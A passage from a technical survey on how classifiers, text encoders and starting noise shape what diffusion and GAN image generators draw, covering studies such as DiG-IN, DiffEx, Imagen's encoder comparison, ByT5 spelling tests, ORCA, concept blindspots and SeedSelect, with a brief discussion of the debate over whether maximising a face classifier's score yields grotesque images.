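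Augustin and colleagues then searched LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of web images, for real photographs of the same things and ran both classifiers on them. For each error, they present two generated pictures and two real ones, and the table gives the confidence in the named class for each picture.

| Class name | What the pictures show | Generated: CLIP | Generated: ConvNeXt | Real: CLIP | Real: ConvNeXt |
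|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waffle iron | Waffles | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.01, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.18, 0.02 |
| Steel arch bridge | Stone arch bridges | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Wooden spoon | Spoons on wooden tables | 0.98, 0.92 | 0.00, 0.04 | 0.94, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.07 |
| Space bar | "Space" and "bar" together | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.81, 0.40 | 0.00, 0.00 |

The real photographs matter because Stable Diffusion gets its prompts through a CLIP text encoder. If CLIP encodes "wooden spoon" as a spoon plus some wood, the generator might draw a wooden table for that reason alone, and the generated pictures would reflect both the encoder and the classifier. No generator made the photographs, and CLIP still classified them as wooden spoons. The generator was used only to find ideas for which photographs to look for.

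These photographs show that the errors occur, but not how often they occur, because the researchers searched for pictures that matched the suspected error. The "space bar" search returned only a few suitable images. ConvNeXt also gave some real waffles a high "waffle iron" score, probably because ImageNet's photographs of waffle irons often include waffles. The bridges are the best-documented case. ImageNet has a separate class, "viaduct", for stone arch bridges, and the zero-shot CLIP classifier labelled 14% of that class's validation photographs "steel arch bridge".

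To find out how CLIP separated the two classes, Augustin and colleagues took some of these misclassified photographs and searched for similar pictures that CLIP would call "viaduct", raising the "viaduct" score while penalising changes to the background. For one photograph, the "steel arch bridge" score fell from 0.82 to 0.01 and the "viaduct" score rose from 0.18 to 0.99. The main visible change was in the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP separates the classes by shape rather than by material. This is a reasonable reading of a few examples, but photographs of steel and stone bridges with the same arch shape could test it more directly.

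Disagreement between two classifiers doesn't show which one is right. A search for disagreements between ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, which have different architectures, produced empty wine glasses that ConvNeXt labelled "goblet" and ViT-B labelled "red wine", both incorrectly. When the researchers repeated the search for CLIP errors with ViT-B in place of ConvNeXt, they found much the same mistakes, so those errors don't depend on a quirk of ConvNeXt.

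DiG-IN can find only pictures that Stable Diffusion can make. That is still a much wider range than earlier methods covered, since many of them filled fixed prompt templates with attributes chosen beforehand. But a search that finds no disagreement is very weak evidence that the classifiers agree, because the generator may be unable to draw the pictures that would divide them, or 15 rounds of adjustment may have been too few.

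### Changing one feature at a time

DiG-IN can discover an error that nobody suspected, but its pictures often change in several ways at once. In 2025, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, in *Explaining in Diffusion*, took a more controlled approach called DiffEx. They give a vision-language model some example pictures and ask it for a hierarchical list of features, such as "beard" with particular kinds of beard under it. A diffusion-based editor then adds or changes one feature s in N pictures, and the classifier scores them before and after:

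I(s) = | average score of edited pictures − average score of originals |

The scores are logits, the raw outputs that a classifier converts into probabilities. Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx starts with broad features and keeps only the most influential ones above a threshold. It then tries their subtypes and keeps a subtype only if it has more influence than its parent.

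Adding a collar raised the "dog" score of a classifier that separates cats from dogs. Kazimi and colleagues suggest that more of the dogs than the cats in the training photographs wore collars, although they do not report a count. If they are right, the collar is a spurious feature like the bird feeder. Dog pictures guided by this classifier would probably show collars more often than the generator's unguided ones.

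The evidence depends on the editor changing nothing except the collar. If the editor also lengthens the animal's snout, the change in score could come from the snout. Changing the classifier also gives a partial check. If the same edits raise the "dog" score for one classifier but not for a second, the first responds to something that the second doesn't, but that could still be the longer snout.

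The user study does not settle this, because it measured how clearly the pictures convey a feature to people, not how cleanly the editor isolated it. Participants looked at explanations of a bird classifier and chose which feature had changed. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx (an earlier method based on GANs), and 53% with Grad-CAM (which highlights the regions of a picture that most affect a classifier's answer). DiffEx also can't find a feature that is missing from its list, whereas DiG-IN needs no list.

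### Why some classifiers guide better than others

An ordinary classifier often guides badly because it was usually trained only on clean pictures and because its gradient contains a lot of meaningless detail. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy pictures, which mainly addresses the first problem. Adversarial training produces robust classifiers and mainly addresses the second.

In adversarial training, the classifier has to give the right answer for the worst small change δ to each picture. Developers minimise the average of

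max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)

where ε limits the size of the change. When ε is small, this is roughly

loss(x, y) + ε ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y)‖

so training penalises any pattern of tiny pixel changes that would have a large effect on the answer. The gradient that remains tends to follow robust features, which are mostly visible ones such as outlines and large patches of colour.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues produced images of recognisable objects without a trained generator. They drew a blurry starting image from a simple statistical model of a class's photographs, then followed a robust classifier's gradient to raise the class score. The starting image supplied some typical colours and layout, but the detail came from the classifier.

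Adversarial training changes what a classifier responds to as well as how well it guides, so the noise that ordinary classifiers tend to produce this way doesn't show that they lack the concepts robust ones have. Augustin and colleagues searched for pictures on which a robust ViT-S and an ordinary one disagreed (ViT-S is a smaller relative of ViT-B). The pictures kept the shape of the object but acquired smooth, cartoon-like surfaces with little texture. For one picture of a cabbage, the robust classifier's confidence rose from 0.57 to 0.82 while the ordinary one's fell from 0.95 to zero. The robust classifier relies more on shape and less on texture than the ordinary one, so a good picture made with the robust classifier is poor evidence about what the ordinary one has learned.

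An experimenter who wants to study an ordinary classifier can instead keep it unchanged and improve the gradient it supplies. The earlier method that drew divers' cages around white sharks needed a second, robust classifier to help with ImageNet pictures. DiG-IN does without one by passing the gradient back through the entire diffusion process, which filters out much of the meaningless detail, and averaging the gradient over many crops of the picture with a little noise added. For a photograph of a finch, an ordinary classifier's gradient was scattered across the picture before averaging and concentrated on the bird afterwards.

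In a user study, participants judged 76.0% of DiG-IN's altered photographs realistic, compared with 40.4% for the earlier method. They preferred DiG-IN's version in 59.5% of cases and the earlier method's in 18.1%. The two methods also used different diffusion models, so the improvement can't be credited to the request alone. Still, the pictures show that an ordinary classifier can provide useful guidance.

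Even a guiding model trained on noisy images can misdirect a generator. In *GLIDE* (2021), Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues trained versions of CLIP on noisy images and used their gradients to steer a diffusion model towards a caption. CLIP guidance achieved better CLIP scores than classifier-free guidance, but human judges preferred the images from classifier-free guidance, both for realism and for how well they matched the caption. The researchers suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples. The CLIP scores came from a model closely related to the guiding model, so only the human judgments could reveal the problem.

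### The most face-like image

A dispute about AI risk depends on how to interpret pictures that a guiding model scores highly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued that human values are "fragile", because if an AI's goals left out a single component, such as boredom, the future it preferred might be worthless to us. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face, yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. She printed eight faces from a website that shows computer-generated portraits, without selecting the best ones, and all of them looked normal. In her view, a child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but machine learning makes much smaller errors.

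Critics objected that she should have looked at the image that a classifier scores as most face-like, which they expected to be grotesque. They argued that an AI pursuing a goal looks for whatever gets the highest score, so a model that works well on typical examples may fail under a powerful search for its errors. The unreadable "digits" that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved are a real example of such a failure.

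Defenders of the analogy answered that nobody makes faces this way. A GAN or diffusion model draws a sample from the faces it has learned, and longer training makes the samples more realistic. One defender set a face generator's latent code to zero, its most probable value, and got an ordinary face. Some also doubted that the proposed test fairly measures whether a model has a concept. An image designed to maximally excite the face-detecting circuits of a human brain might look just as strange, and nobody would infer from it that people don't know what a face is.

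The two sides are partly talking about different networks. The website used a GAN trained only on faces, so no guiding model was involved when it produced a portrait. Its pictures are good evidence that a generator can learn what faces look like, including details that no one wrote down, but they do not test whether a classifier's score would remain sensible if someone tried to maximise it. A grotesque image with a very high score would show that the classifier gives high scores to at least some things that are not faces, but not that it fails on photographs of people.

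Whether that counts as a gap in the classifier's concept of a face depends on what the classifier is for. A camera that looks for faces in holiday photographs will never encounter such an image, so the error hardly matters. It matters a great deal if a search uses the same score as its target, because the search will tend to find the error. Grace acknowledges that the size of the error matters, and argues that it has looked small for the things AI has learned so far. The critics can accept this for typical pictures and still doubt it for the ones a search would find.

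The CLIP errors weaken any neat division between everyday pictures and strange ones. Augustin and colleagues searched for high-scoring pictures, but only among those Stable Diffusion could draw. The search found spoons on wooden tables, and CLIP made the same mistake on real photographs. A high-scoring picture can therefore expose an error that also occurs in ordinary use. Showing the classifier natural pictures with the same features is a practical way to tell such an error from one that arises only under a search.

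The results with robust classifiers also suggest that a classifier's training affects whether a search produces grotesque images. Santurkar and colleagues got recognisable objects using only a classifier's gradient, though they took a limited number of steps from a sensible starting image and did not seek the highest possible score.

One critic proposed training a diffusion model on every kind of picture except faces, then using a classifier to steer it towards a face. He predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get. If he is right, the result would support his view that realistic faces depend heavily on a generator that can already draw them. It would be much weaker evidence about the classifier, because a generator that has never seen a face might fail even with a perfect classifier.

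## Changing the text encoder of an image generator

A text encoder is harder to swap than a classifier, because the generator has learned to draw from one particular encoder's embeddings. Another encoder's vectors may have the wrong length, and even vectors of the right length would be meaningless to the generator. Experimenters therefore usually train a new generator for each encoder, which means that both networks change:

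ε₁(xₜ, E₁(prompt)) versus ε₂(xₜ, E₂(prompt))

If only the second system draws "a red cube and a blue ball" correctly, E₂ may contain information that E₁ lacks, or the same information may have been easier for ε₂ to learn from. Ready-made encoders also tend to differ in size, training data and how they split text, so it can be unclear which difference mattered.

If an encoder gives two prompts identical embeddings, no generator can treat them differently. So if a generator reliably puts the colours on the right objects, even when the prompt swaps them, its encoder must give the two prompts different embeddings.

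Distinguishing prompts is easy, however. Giving each word an arbitrary vector and keeping the words in order would preserve the entire prompt, but the generator would have to learn from captioned pictures what every word means. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses such fixed random vectors as a baseline for T5. In practice, an embedding's usefulness depends on whether it presents information in a form that a generator can easily learn to use.

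### T5 and CLIP in Imagen

Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) introduced Google's image generator Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. They compared two frozen text encoders for it, T5-XXL (trained on text alone) and CLIP's text encoder, by training a separate diffusion model on each.

With captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the encoders performed about equally on two automatic measures, CLIP score and FID. FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

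Saharia and colleagues then trained larger, billion-parameter generators and tested them on DrawBench. This is their set of 200 harder prompts in 11 categories, such as counting, colours and quoted text. For every prompt, human raters compared eight pictures from each system. In all 11 categories, they more often judged the T5-XXL pictures a better match for the prompt.

The automatic scores may have missed a difference that people could see. CLIP is poor at counting, as Saharia and colleagues note, and its score can't reliably penalise mistakes that CLIP doesn't detect. But the human evaluation also used different prompts. A typical COCO caption is easy to encode, whereas "a horse riding an astronaut" requires the encoder to preserve who is riding whom. Asking people to rate the COCO pictures from both systems would help to show whether the human raters or the new prompts made the difference.

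Saharia and colleagues infer that language models encode complex prompts better than encoders trained to match text with pictures. Size could also explain the difference, since T5-XXL's encoder has 4.6 billion parameters and CLIP's has roughly 0.12 billion, and larger versions of T5 gave better results than smaller ones.

*eDiff-I* (2022) describes another generator, which uses both encoders, so they can be compared without retraining. It reports that pictures made from the CLIP embeddings alone usually had the right main object but were weak on composition, counting and written text. With T5 alone, the composition was better, but details such as dog breeds were worse.

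### What the encoder knows about spelling

Spelling is a better test case because researchers can measure it both in the encoder alone and in the pictures. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) measured it in both to find out why the image generators of the time misspelled words on signs. They suspected the tokens, because T5 turns most common words into a single token, an entry in a list that carries no direct information about the word's letters. ByT5, a relative of T5, reads text byte by byte, so it receives the letters.

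They first evaluated the encoders with their WikiSpell test, in which a model receives a word and has to output its letters separated by spaces. They froze each encoder, trained the rest of the language model on 10,000 words, and tested it on other words. In another version, they trained the encoder too.

| Test words | T5-XXL, encoder frozen | T5-XXL, encoder also trained | ByT5-XXL, encoder frozen |
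|---|---|---|---|
| Most common 1% | 66% | 68% | 98% |
| Least common 50% | 65% | 90% | 98% |

Training T5's encoder helped a lot with rare words, which consist of several tokens that also occur in other words. It hardly helped with common words, because training on other words doesn't teach the model to spell a word that has its own token. This suggests that T5 had never learned the spellings of many common words. However, a model can learn to spell without receiving individual letters as input. PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that also lacks this input, spelled at least 99% of the English words correctly.

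Liu and colleagues next trained five image generators on the same 400 million captioned pictures for the same number of steps, changing only the encoder. For each of 500 words, they asked every generator for four pictures of a sign with that word on it, then checked the signs with text-recognition software. The generators with ByT5 were at least 25 percentage points more accurate than those with T5 on the most common words, and at least 30 points more accurate on the rarest.

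The software probably understated the difference. In a manual check of pictures it had marked as misspelled, 34% of those from the ByT5-XXL generator were spelled correctly, compared with 9% from the T5-XXL generator.

The types of error also point to the encoder. Only the T5 generators replaced part of a word with something of similar meaning or sound, as in "accomidate". When the prompt contained an irregular past tense such as "fought", they wrongly added "-ed" in 11% of pictures, while the generators with access to letters never made this mistake. All the generators sometimes dropped, repeated or merged letters, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the image generator's difficulty arranging shapes.

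Repeated sampling separated the two kinds of error fairly well. The T5 generators got at least 10% of the most common words wrong in all four pictures, while the ByT5 generators never did this. An error that recurs in every picture suggests that the request lacks the spelling, while an occasional error suggests that the generator has the spelling but sometimes draws it badly. Repetition alone wouldn't prove that the spelling is missing, since a generator can make the same error consistently for other reasons, but here it agrees with the direct test of the encoders.

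Several rival explanations fit less well:

- Encoder size can't explain the gain, because ByT5-XL did better than T5-XXL despite being 43% smaller.
- Longer training did not close the gap. A version of Imagen that used T5-XXL trained more than six times as long and remained at least 15 points behind on common words.
- ByT5 had learned from over 100 languages, but this would be more likely to harm its English than to help it.

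The most controlled comparison kept T5-XXL and added a small ByT5 encoder, which increased the total encoder size by only 4.8%. This generator also spelled better than every system without access to letters.

The fault lay in the encoder, although the generators could in principle have compensated by learning spelling from the training images. In a sample of 100 of these images, about 60 showed text that matched their captions. But a generator would have had to learn the appearance of each token separately, with little help from T5's embeddings.

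On 60% of DrawBench prompts, raters judged that the T5-XXL generator's pictures fit the prompt better than those of the pure ByT5 generators. The ByT5 pictures were more likely to leave out an object or give it its usual colour instead of the requested one. ByT5 may represent ordinary English less well, since it was trained on about 70 times less of it. Liu and colleagues also suggest that ByT5 may have needed a higher guidance scale, which they had not tuned. They did not test the encoder separately for these errors, so the cause remains unclear.

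### Removing or shrinking an encoder

Some newer experiments avoid retraining the generator. Stable Diffusion 3 uses two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL, and its developers trained it with each encoder randomly left out 46.3% of the time. If the omissions were independent, the generator received all three embeddings in about 15% of training examples and only the two CLIP embeddings in about 13%. Because these shares are so close, removing T5 after training is a fair test.

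In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), people preferred images made without T5 to those made with it 50% of the time for appearance, 46% for following the prompt and 38% for text within the image. T5 mattered mainly for this text, and much less for appearance and following the prompt than Imagen's results might suggest.

The design of the generator may explain part of this difference. Imagen's denoising network is a U-Net, an older design that shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer, which treats the picture as a sequence of patches. Spingarn and colleagues trained one generator of each type with the same frozen T5 encoder, then tested both with their averaged embeddings, which keep only each word's meaning and position. A vision-language model judged the pictures no worse than usual in 67.56%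 of cases for the transformer and 26.27% for the U-Net. For the older U-Net models SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1, the figures were 4% and 0.2%.

Spingarn and colleagues conclude that U-Nets rely on the encoder to interpret the sentence, while transformers do much of this themselves. But the altered embeddings were averages that neither generator had seen in training, so another possible explanation is that U-Nets handle unfamiliar input less well. Either way, the same change to the request affected the two generators very differently, so an encoder's importance can't be judged by testing only one of them.

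The transformers did need context for some prompts. When a DrawBench prompt asked for written text, the judge rated the pictures from the altered embeddings as no worse than usual only 24% to 37% of the time, depending on the model. Quotation marks change the embedding of the word they enclose, and the averaging removed this signal.

It is also possible to keep the generator and train a new encoder to fit it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replaced T5-XXL in the image model FLUX.1-dev with smaller versions of T5. For each prompt, they ran FLUX with both encoders on the same noisy picture and adjusted the small one to reduce

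‖ε(xₜ, E_small(prompt)) − ε(xₜ, E_XXL(prompt))‖²

So the small encoder had to match T5-XXL only in its effect on FLUX's predictions. The table gives benchmark scores for three skills and the percentage of pictures containing the requested word.

| Encoder | Colour | Shape | Counting | Correct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL (original) | 79.1 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 59.3% |
| T5-XL | 77.8 | 54.9 | 58.4 | 57.7% |
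| T5-Base | 73.4 | 43.5 | 55.3 | 42.4% |
| T5-Small | 72.6 | 39.6 | 53.5 | 12.0% |

T5-Base is about 50 times smaller than T5-XXL, yet switching to it lowered FLUX's colour score by less than six points. Spelling declined far more. Scores for depth relations, such as one object being in front of another, stayed at about 40 with every encoder, so a larger encoder evidently didn't help FLUX with them.

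These results show how small an encoder can be and still guide FLUX, but not what an ordinary T5-Base has learned. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained the small encoders through FLUX itself, on the same kinds of prompts as in the test, so the encoders had learned specifically what FLUX responds to.

### Large language models as encoders

When a large language model serves as the text encoder, it matters a great deal which layer's output the generator uses. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained 27 generators with 12 encoders for *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. All the generators had the same U-Net design and were trained with the same recipe on the same 46 million captioned pictures. GPT-4o scored how well their images matched 1,600 prompts.

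| Encoder | Source of the embeddings | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Last layer | 0.622 |
| T5-XXL | Last layer | 0.741 |
| T5-XXL | Average of all layers | 0.747 |
| Mistral-7B | Last layer | 0.675 |
| Mistral-7B | Layer 15 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B | Average of all layers | 0.769 |

Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, did worse than T5 as a text encoder when the image generator used only its last layer. It did better than T5 when the generator used an average of its layers, after they were put on a common scale. Mistral itself was unchanged, so the first result reflected the choice of layer rather than how well Mistral understands prompts. Wang, Ge and colleagues suggest that the last layers of such a model specialise in predicting the next word, so information useful for drawing is easier to find in earlier layers.

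Every system used a guidance scale of 7 because changing the scale could affect the score even more than changing the encoder. This makes the comparison consistent, but one scale may not suit every encoder equally well.

### Missing or misaligned information

Adding T5 to CLIP has not solved binding. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (Marioriyad, Soleymani Baghshah and colleagues, 2024) compared nine image models on prompts that assign colours to objects, using a visual question-answering model as judge. FLUX.1-dev, which uses both encoders, scored 0.771 out of 1. The two versions of LlamaGen, which generates a picture piece by piece the way a language model generates text, scored only 0.271 and 0.285 despite using T5. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.376 with CLIP alone. These systems also differ in their generators and training data, but a more capable encoder does not guarantee better binding.

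Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *ORCA* that the binding problem is "not one of missing information but of misaligned information". They think T5 already represents which colour belongs to which object, but in a form shaped by language, and that ordinary diffusion training does too little to make the generator connect this with the layout of a picture. Their method changes only the training loss and leaves both encoders frozen.

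ORCA first computes a difference between the two embeddings of the prompt:

Δ = W z_T5 − z_CLIP

Here W is a learned matrix that converts T5's embedding to the same length as CLIP's. The difference is meant to capture what T5 represents and CLIP does not. A small network turns Δ into K(Δ), a set of 64 perpendicular directions in the generator's internal state h. Meanwhile DINOv2, a frozen image-recognition network, processes the clean training picture x, and ORCA keeps the 64 main components of its output as a target, z(x). The generator then learns to minimise

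denoising loss + λ ‖z(x) − K(Δ)ᵀh‖²

The second term rewards the generator for representing the finished picture's visual content along directions that depend on the prompt. The extra parts are discarded after training, so generation works as before.

The table shows results for the largest generator, which has 458 million parameters. GenEval is a benchmark that tests objects, counts, colours and positions, with higher scores being better. REPA and REG are earlier methods that also train a generator to match the features of an image-recognition network, but they don't use directions that depend on the prompt.

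| Training method | Steps | FID | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200,000 | 24.71 | 0.195 |
| Standard | 400,000 | 24.01 | 0.247 |
| REPA | 400,000 | 20.05 | 0.275 |
| REG | 200,000 | 18.57 | 0.258 |
| ORCA | 200,000 | 16.65 | 0.291 |

The encoders were identical throughout, so the improvement can't have come from more informative embeddings. The embeddings already contained enough information to avoid at least some of the failures under standard training.

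Whether that information was "misaligned" is less certain. Running standard training for longer also raised the GenEval score, from 0.195 to 0.247, so the generator may just have needed more training. To show that the difference Δ matters, Hemmat and colleagues replaced it with other inputs and trained for 150,000 steps. FID was 17.32 with Δ, 19.37 with T5 alone and 19.53 with a fixed random input, compared with 24.26 for standard training. The fixed random input thus produced about two thirds of the improvement in FID, although it carried no information about the prompt. FID measures general picture quality, not binding, and they report no GenEval scores for this comparison.

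Most of the difficult prompts still failed. At 150,000 steps, ORCA raised the score for giving two objects their requested colours from 0.023 to 0.068. The remaining failures could have any cause, including information that really is missing. The models were also small, with 130 to 458 million parameters compared with 12 billion for FLUX.1, and were trained only on COCO. Hemmat and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and two runs with nominally the same settings differed by 0.56 in FID.

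### Generators that learn language from captions

A single network can process both the text and the images. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Halcyon, a family of such models that learned language only from the captions of 100 million pictures. A version with 0.52 billion parameters scored 0.449 on GenEval, slightly above the 0.432 of a diffusion model that used the pretrained language model Qwen3-1.7B as its encoder. A version with 1.6 billion parameters scored 0.535.

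Halcyon differs from that diffusion model in more than its treatment of language, so the comparison alone doesn't show that pretrained encoders are unnecessary. Tests within a single design are more informative. Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained one Halcyon model on text alone for a long period before its full training on captioned pictures. It scored 49.2 on their version of FID, compared with 48.0 without the extra text. They also started one model from the trained weights of Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 47.8, and another of the same design from random weights, which scored 46.6. Language pretraining gave no measurable advantage in picture quality in either test.

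They also retrained LlamaGen with a T5 encoder about one eleventh the size of the original. Its GenEval score fell only from 0.305 to 0.285. LlamaGen apparently gained little from the larger encoder, though that encoder may still contain much more information than the smaller one.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of learning text and images together. Joint training makes it harder to attribute a failure to one part of the system, because the text representation adapts to whatever the image-making part can use. If a jointly trained system puts a colour on the wrong object, its text representation may be poor because its image training never rewarded a better one. Halcyon also has no separate encoder that an experimenter could remove and test, so it is hard to separate its understanding of the prompt from its drawing.

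## Checking what the generator is able to draw

The absence of lone dumbbells is weak evidence about the guiding model unless the generator could have drawn one. To check whether it could, researchers can compare generated pictures with real ones, learn a new input for the generator, look for better starting noise, or give the generator features computed from a real picture. But a generator that can draw a lone dumbbell may still do so too rarely, as in case A of the dumbbell example.

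### Counting objects in real and generated pictures

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) studied GANs trained on photographs of either bedrooms or churches. These GANs take no prompt or class label, so no guiding model could be responsible for anything missing from their pictures. The researchers used a segmentation network to label every pixel in 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real ones with one of 336 object classes, then compared the average area of each class. The church GAN drew too few people, cars and fences.

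They summarised the differences in one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

Here μ is the average pixel count for each class, Σ is the covariance of those counts, and g and t stand for generated and training pictures. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, the newest of the three. Two random samples of real bedrooms were 5.57 apart, so even StyleGAN's error was larger than sampling noise.

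The GANs drew plausible scenes without the missing objects, rather than drawing those objects as smudges or deformed shapes. A picture can therefore look good even if its generator cannot draw some kinds of object.

Counting can't show whether a GAN is unable to draw something or merely unlikely to. To test this, Bau and colleagues split the generator G into its early layers and its later layers, G_f, and searched for intermediate values that would make G_f reproduce a real photograph. G_f can produce every picture that G can, so if G_f can't produce a picture, neither can G. On pictures that the GAN itself had made, the search was more than 99% accurate. When the search was run on photographs, large human figures were missing from the reconstructions, and the bedroom GAN turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

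A successful reconstruction proves less than a failed one, because G_f may have used intermediate values that the early layers never produce. But the search could still have caused some of the failures on photographs, since it penalised values far from its first guess and the 99% figure comes from the GAN's own pictures.

### Blindspots in text-to-image models

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison without a fixed list of objects. The researchers took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B and had four models that are now old (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) draw a new picture from each caption.

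To get their list of concepts, they trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2's features. This is a network that rebuilds each set of features by combining a few entries from a large dictionary it has learned. The dictionary had 32,000 entries, and the researchers treated each one as a concept. Their measure for concept k is

δ(k) = σ(average of ξₖ over generated pictures − average of ξₖ over real pictures)

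where ξₖ is how strongly a picture activates entry k, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means that the concept is equally strong in both sets. Below 0.1 the researchers call it suppressed, and above 0.9 exaggerated.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while palm trees and wooden background textures were exaggerated. The distribution of δ leaned towards suppression in all four models.

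A concept counts as suppressed when δ falls below 0.1, which requires its average activation to drop by more than 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9). Activations are never negative, so a concept that averages less than 2.2 in real photographs could not count as suppressed even if a model never drew it. Rare concepts would be expected to have low averages, yet Bohacek and colleagues found larger discrepancies for them than for common ones. Their calculation may therefore scale the activations in a way that the formula leaves out.

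The measure can't show how much of a blindspot comes from the text encoder and how much from the generator, because it treats the whole path from caption to picture as a black box. The bird feeder blindspot may come from neither network, because many captions may never have mentioned the feeder in the photograph. The paper includes a document whose caption refers to the white background that the models failed to draw, but δ covers all 10,000 pairs, whatever their captions mention.

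Stable Diffusion 1.5's δ values correlated at 0.82 with those of version 2.1, but only at 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Many blindspots are therefore specific to one system, even though all four were trained on LAION-5B. But these systems differ in both encoder and generator, so comparing them doesn't show which one causes the blindspots either. A fairer test would use only captions that name the concept, and would keep the generator fixed while changing its input.

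### Learning a new word

Textual inversion changes the input in this way. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, start with three to five pictures of something and add a made-up word to the text encoder's vocabulary. They then look for the word vector v that best helps the diffusion model to remove noise from those pictures:

v* = arg min over v of the average ‖n − ε(xₜ, E(prompt containing v))‖²

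Here n is the added noise, and the prompts are neutral, such as "A photo of" followed by the new word. The text encoder E and the diffusion model ε stay frozen, unlike in the experiments that train a new encoder for an existing generator. The search took 5,000 steps, or about two hours.

The new vector enters before the encoder's layers process the sentence. If the thing then appears, those layers can pass on a request for it and the generator can draw it. In that case, the original prompt lacked a suitable word vector.

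The clearest example is the word "doctor", for which the model's pictures varied little in apparent gender and ethnicity. When the researchers replaced the word with a vector learned from a small, more diverse set of pictures, the results became more diverse. The generator could evidently draw such doctors, but the word "doctor" rarely led to them. The researchers showed this with sample pictures and did not count how often it worked.

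Most of their other examples were particular objects, such as an unusual mug or teapot, for which no word exists. They asked people to describe these objects well enough for an artist to recreate them, in up to 12 or up to 30 words. The learned vectors gave closer likenesses than the descriptions, and participants in a user study agreed. These results are good evidence that the generator could draw something close to the objects, but they only weakly support a gap in the encoder's concepts, because a description may have left out a detail such as the pattern on a teapot.

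A learned vector also doesn't always behave like a word. Gal and colleagues found that vectors close to those of real words combined well with the rest of a prompt but captured less detail. More distant vectors gave better likenesses, but instructions such as putting the object on a beach had less effect. If a distant vector works, the generator can draw the object, but we still don't know whether any ordinary prompt could get the same result.

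Failure is harder to interpret. The method often captured the general idea of an object but not its precise shape, and it couldn't place two learned objects side by side. The researchers suspect the second failure occurred because the method learned each word from pictures of a single object, so the generator might still be able to draw the pair with a different request. They also acknowledge that their CLIP-based automatic score is not very sensitive to shape.

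For most prompts, the best of 16 generated pictures was chosen by hand. This does little harm in a test of whether the generator can draw something, where one clearly correct picture is enough, but it would be misleading in a study of how often a method works.

### Changing only the starting noise

One can also keep the prompt and both networks fixed and change only the diffusion model's starting noise. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, first had Stable Diffusion draw 100 pictures for each ImageNet class and checked them with a separate classifier. They ranked the classes by how often their names occurred in the captions of LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. For the rarest quarter of classes, whose names each occurred fewer than 10,000 times, the classifier recognised only about half of the pictures as the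 right class.

They suspected that the model could draw a common concept from almost any starting noise, but a rare one only from certain noise patterns. Their method, SeedSelect, looks for those patterns with the help of a few real pictures of the concept. It generates a picture and computes

loss = λ · (CLIP distance to the average real picture) + (1 − λ) · (average distance to the real pictures in compressed form)

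The compressed form is the smaller representation that Stable Diffusion denoises. SeedSelect gets its gradient much as DiG-IN does, but adjusts only the noise. It stops when the loss no longer falls, usually after one to four minutes.

Human raters saw a SeedSelect picture next to one from a version of Stable Diffusion given extra training on real examples of the class. They chose the picture that fitted the class better, or neither.

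| Classes | SeedSelect | Extra training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, over 1 million occurrences | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| ImageNet, 10,000 to 1 million | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| ImageNet, under 10,000 | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| Plant and animal species (iNaturalist) | 72% | 14% | 13% |

The advantage was largest for rare classes, as the hypothesis predicts. Samuel and colleagues also compared SeedSelect with ordinary Stable Diffusion on hands, a well-known weakness of image models at the time. Raters thought SeedSelect's picture matched the prompt better in 70% of cases, and Stable Diffusion's in 16%. Raters were choosing between two pictures, so these figures don't show how often either method's pictures were correct.

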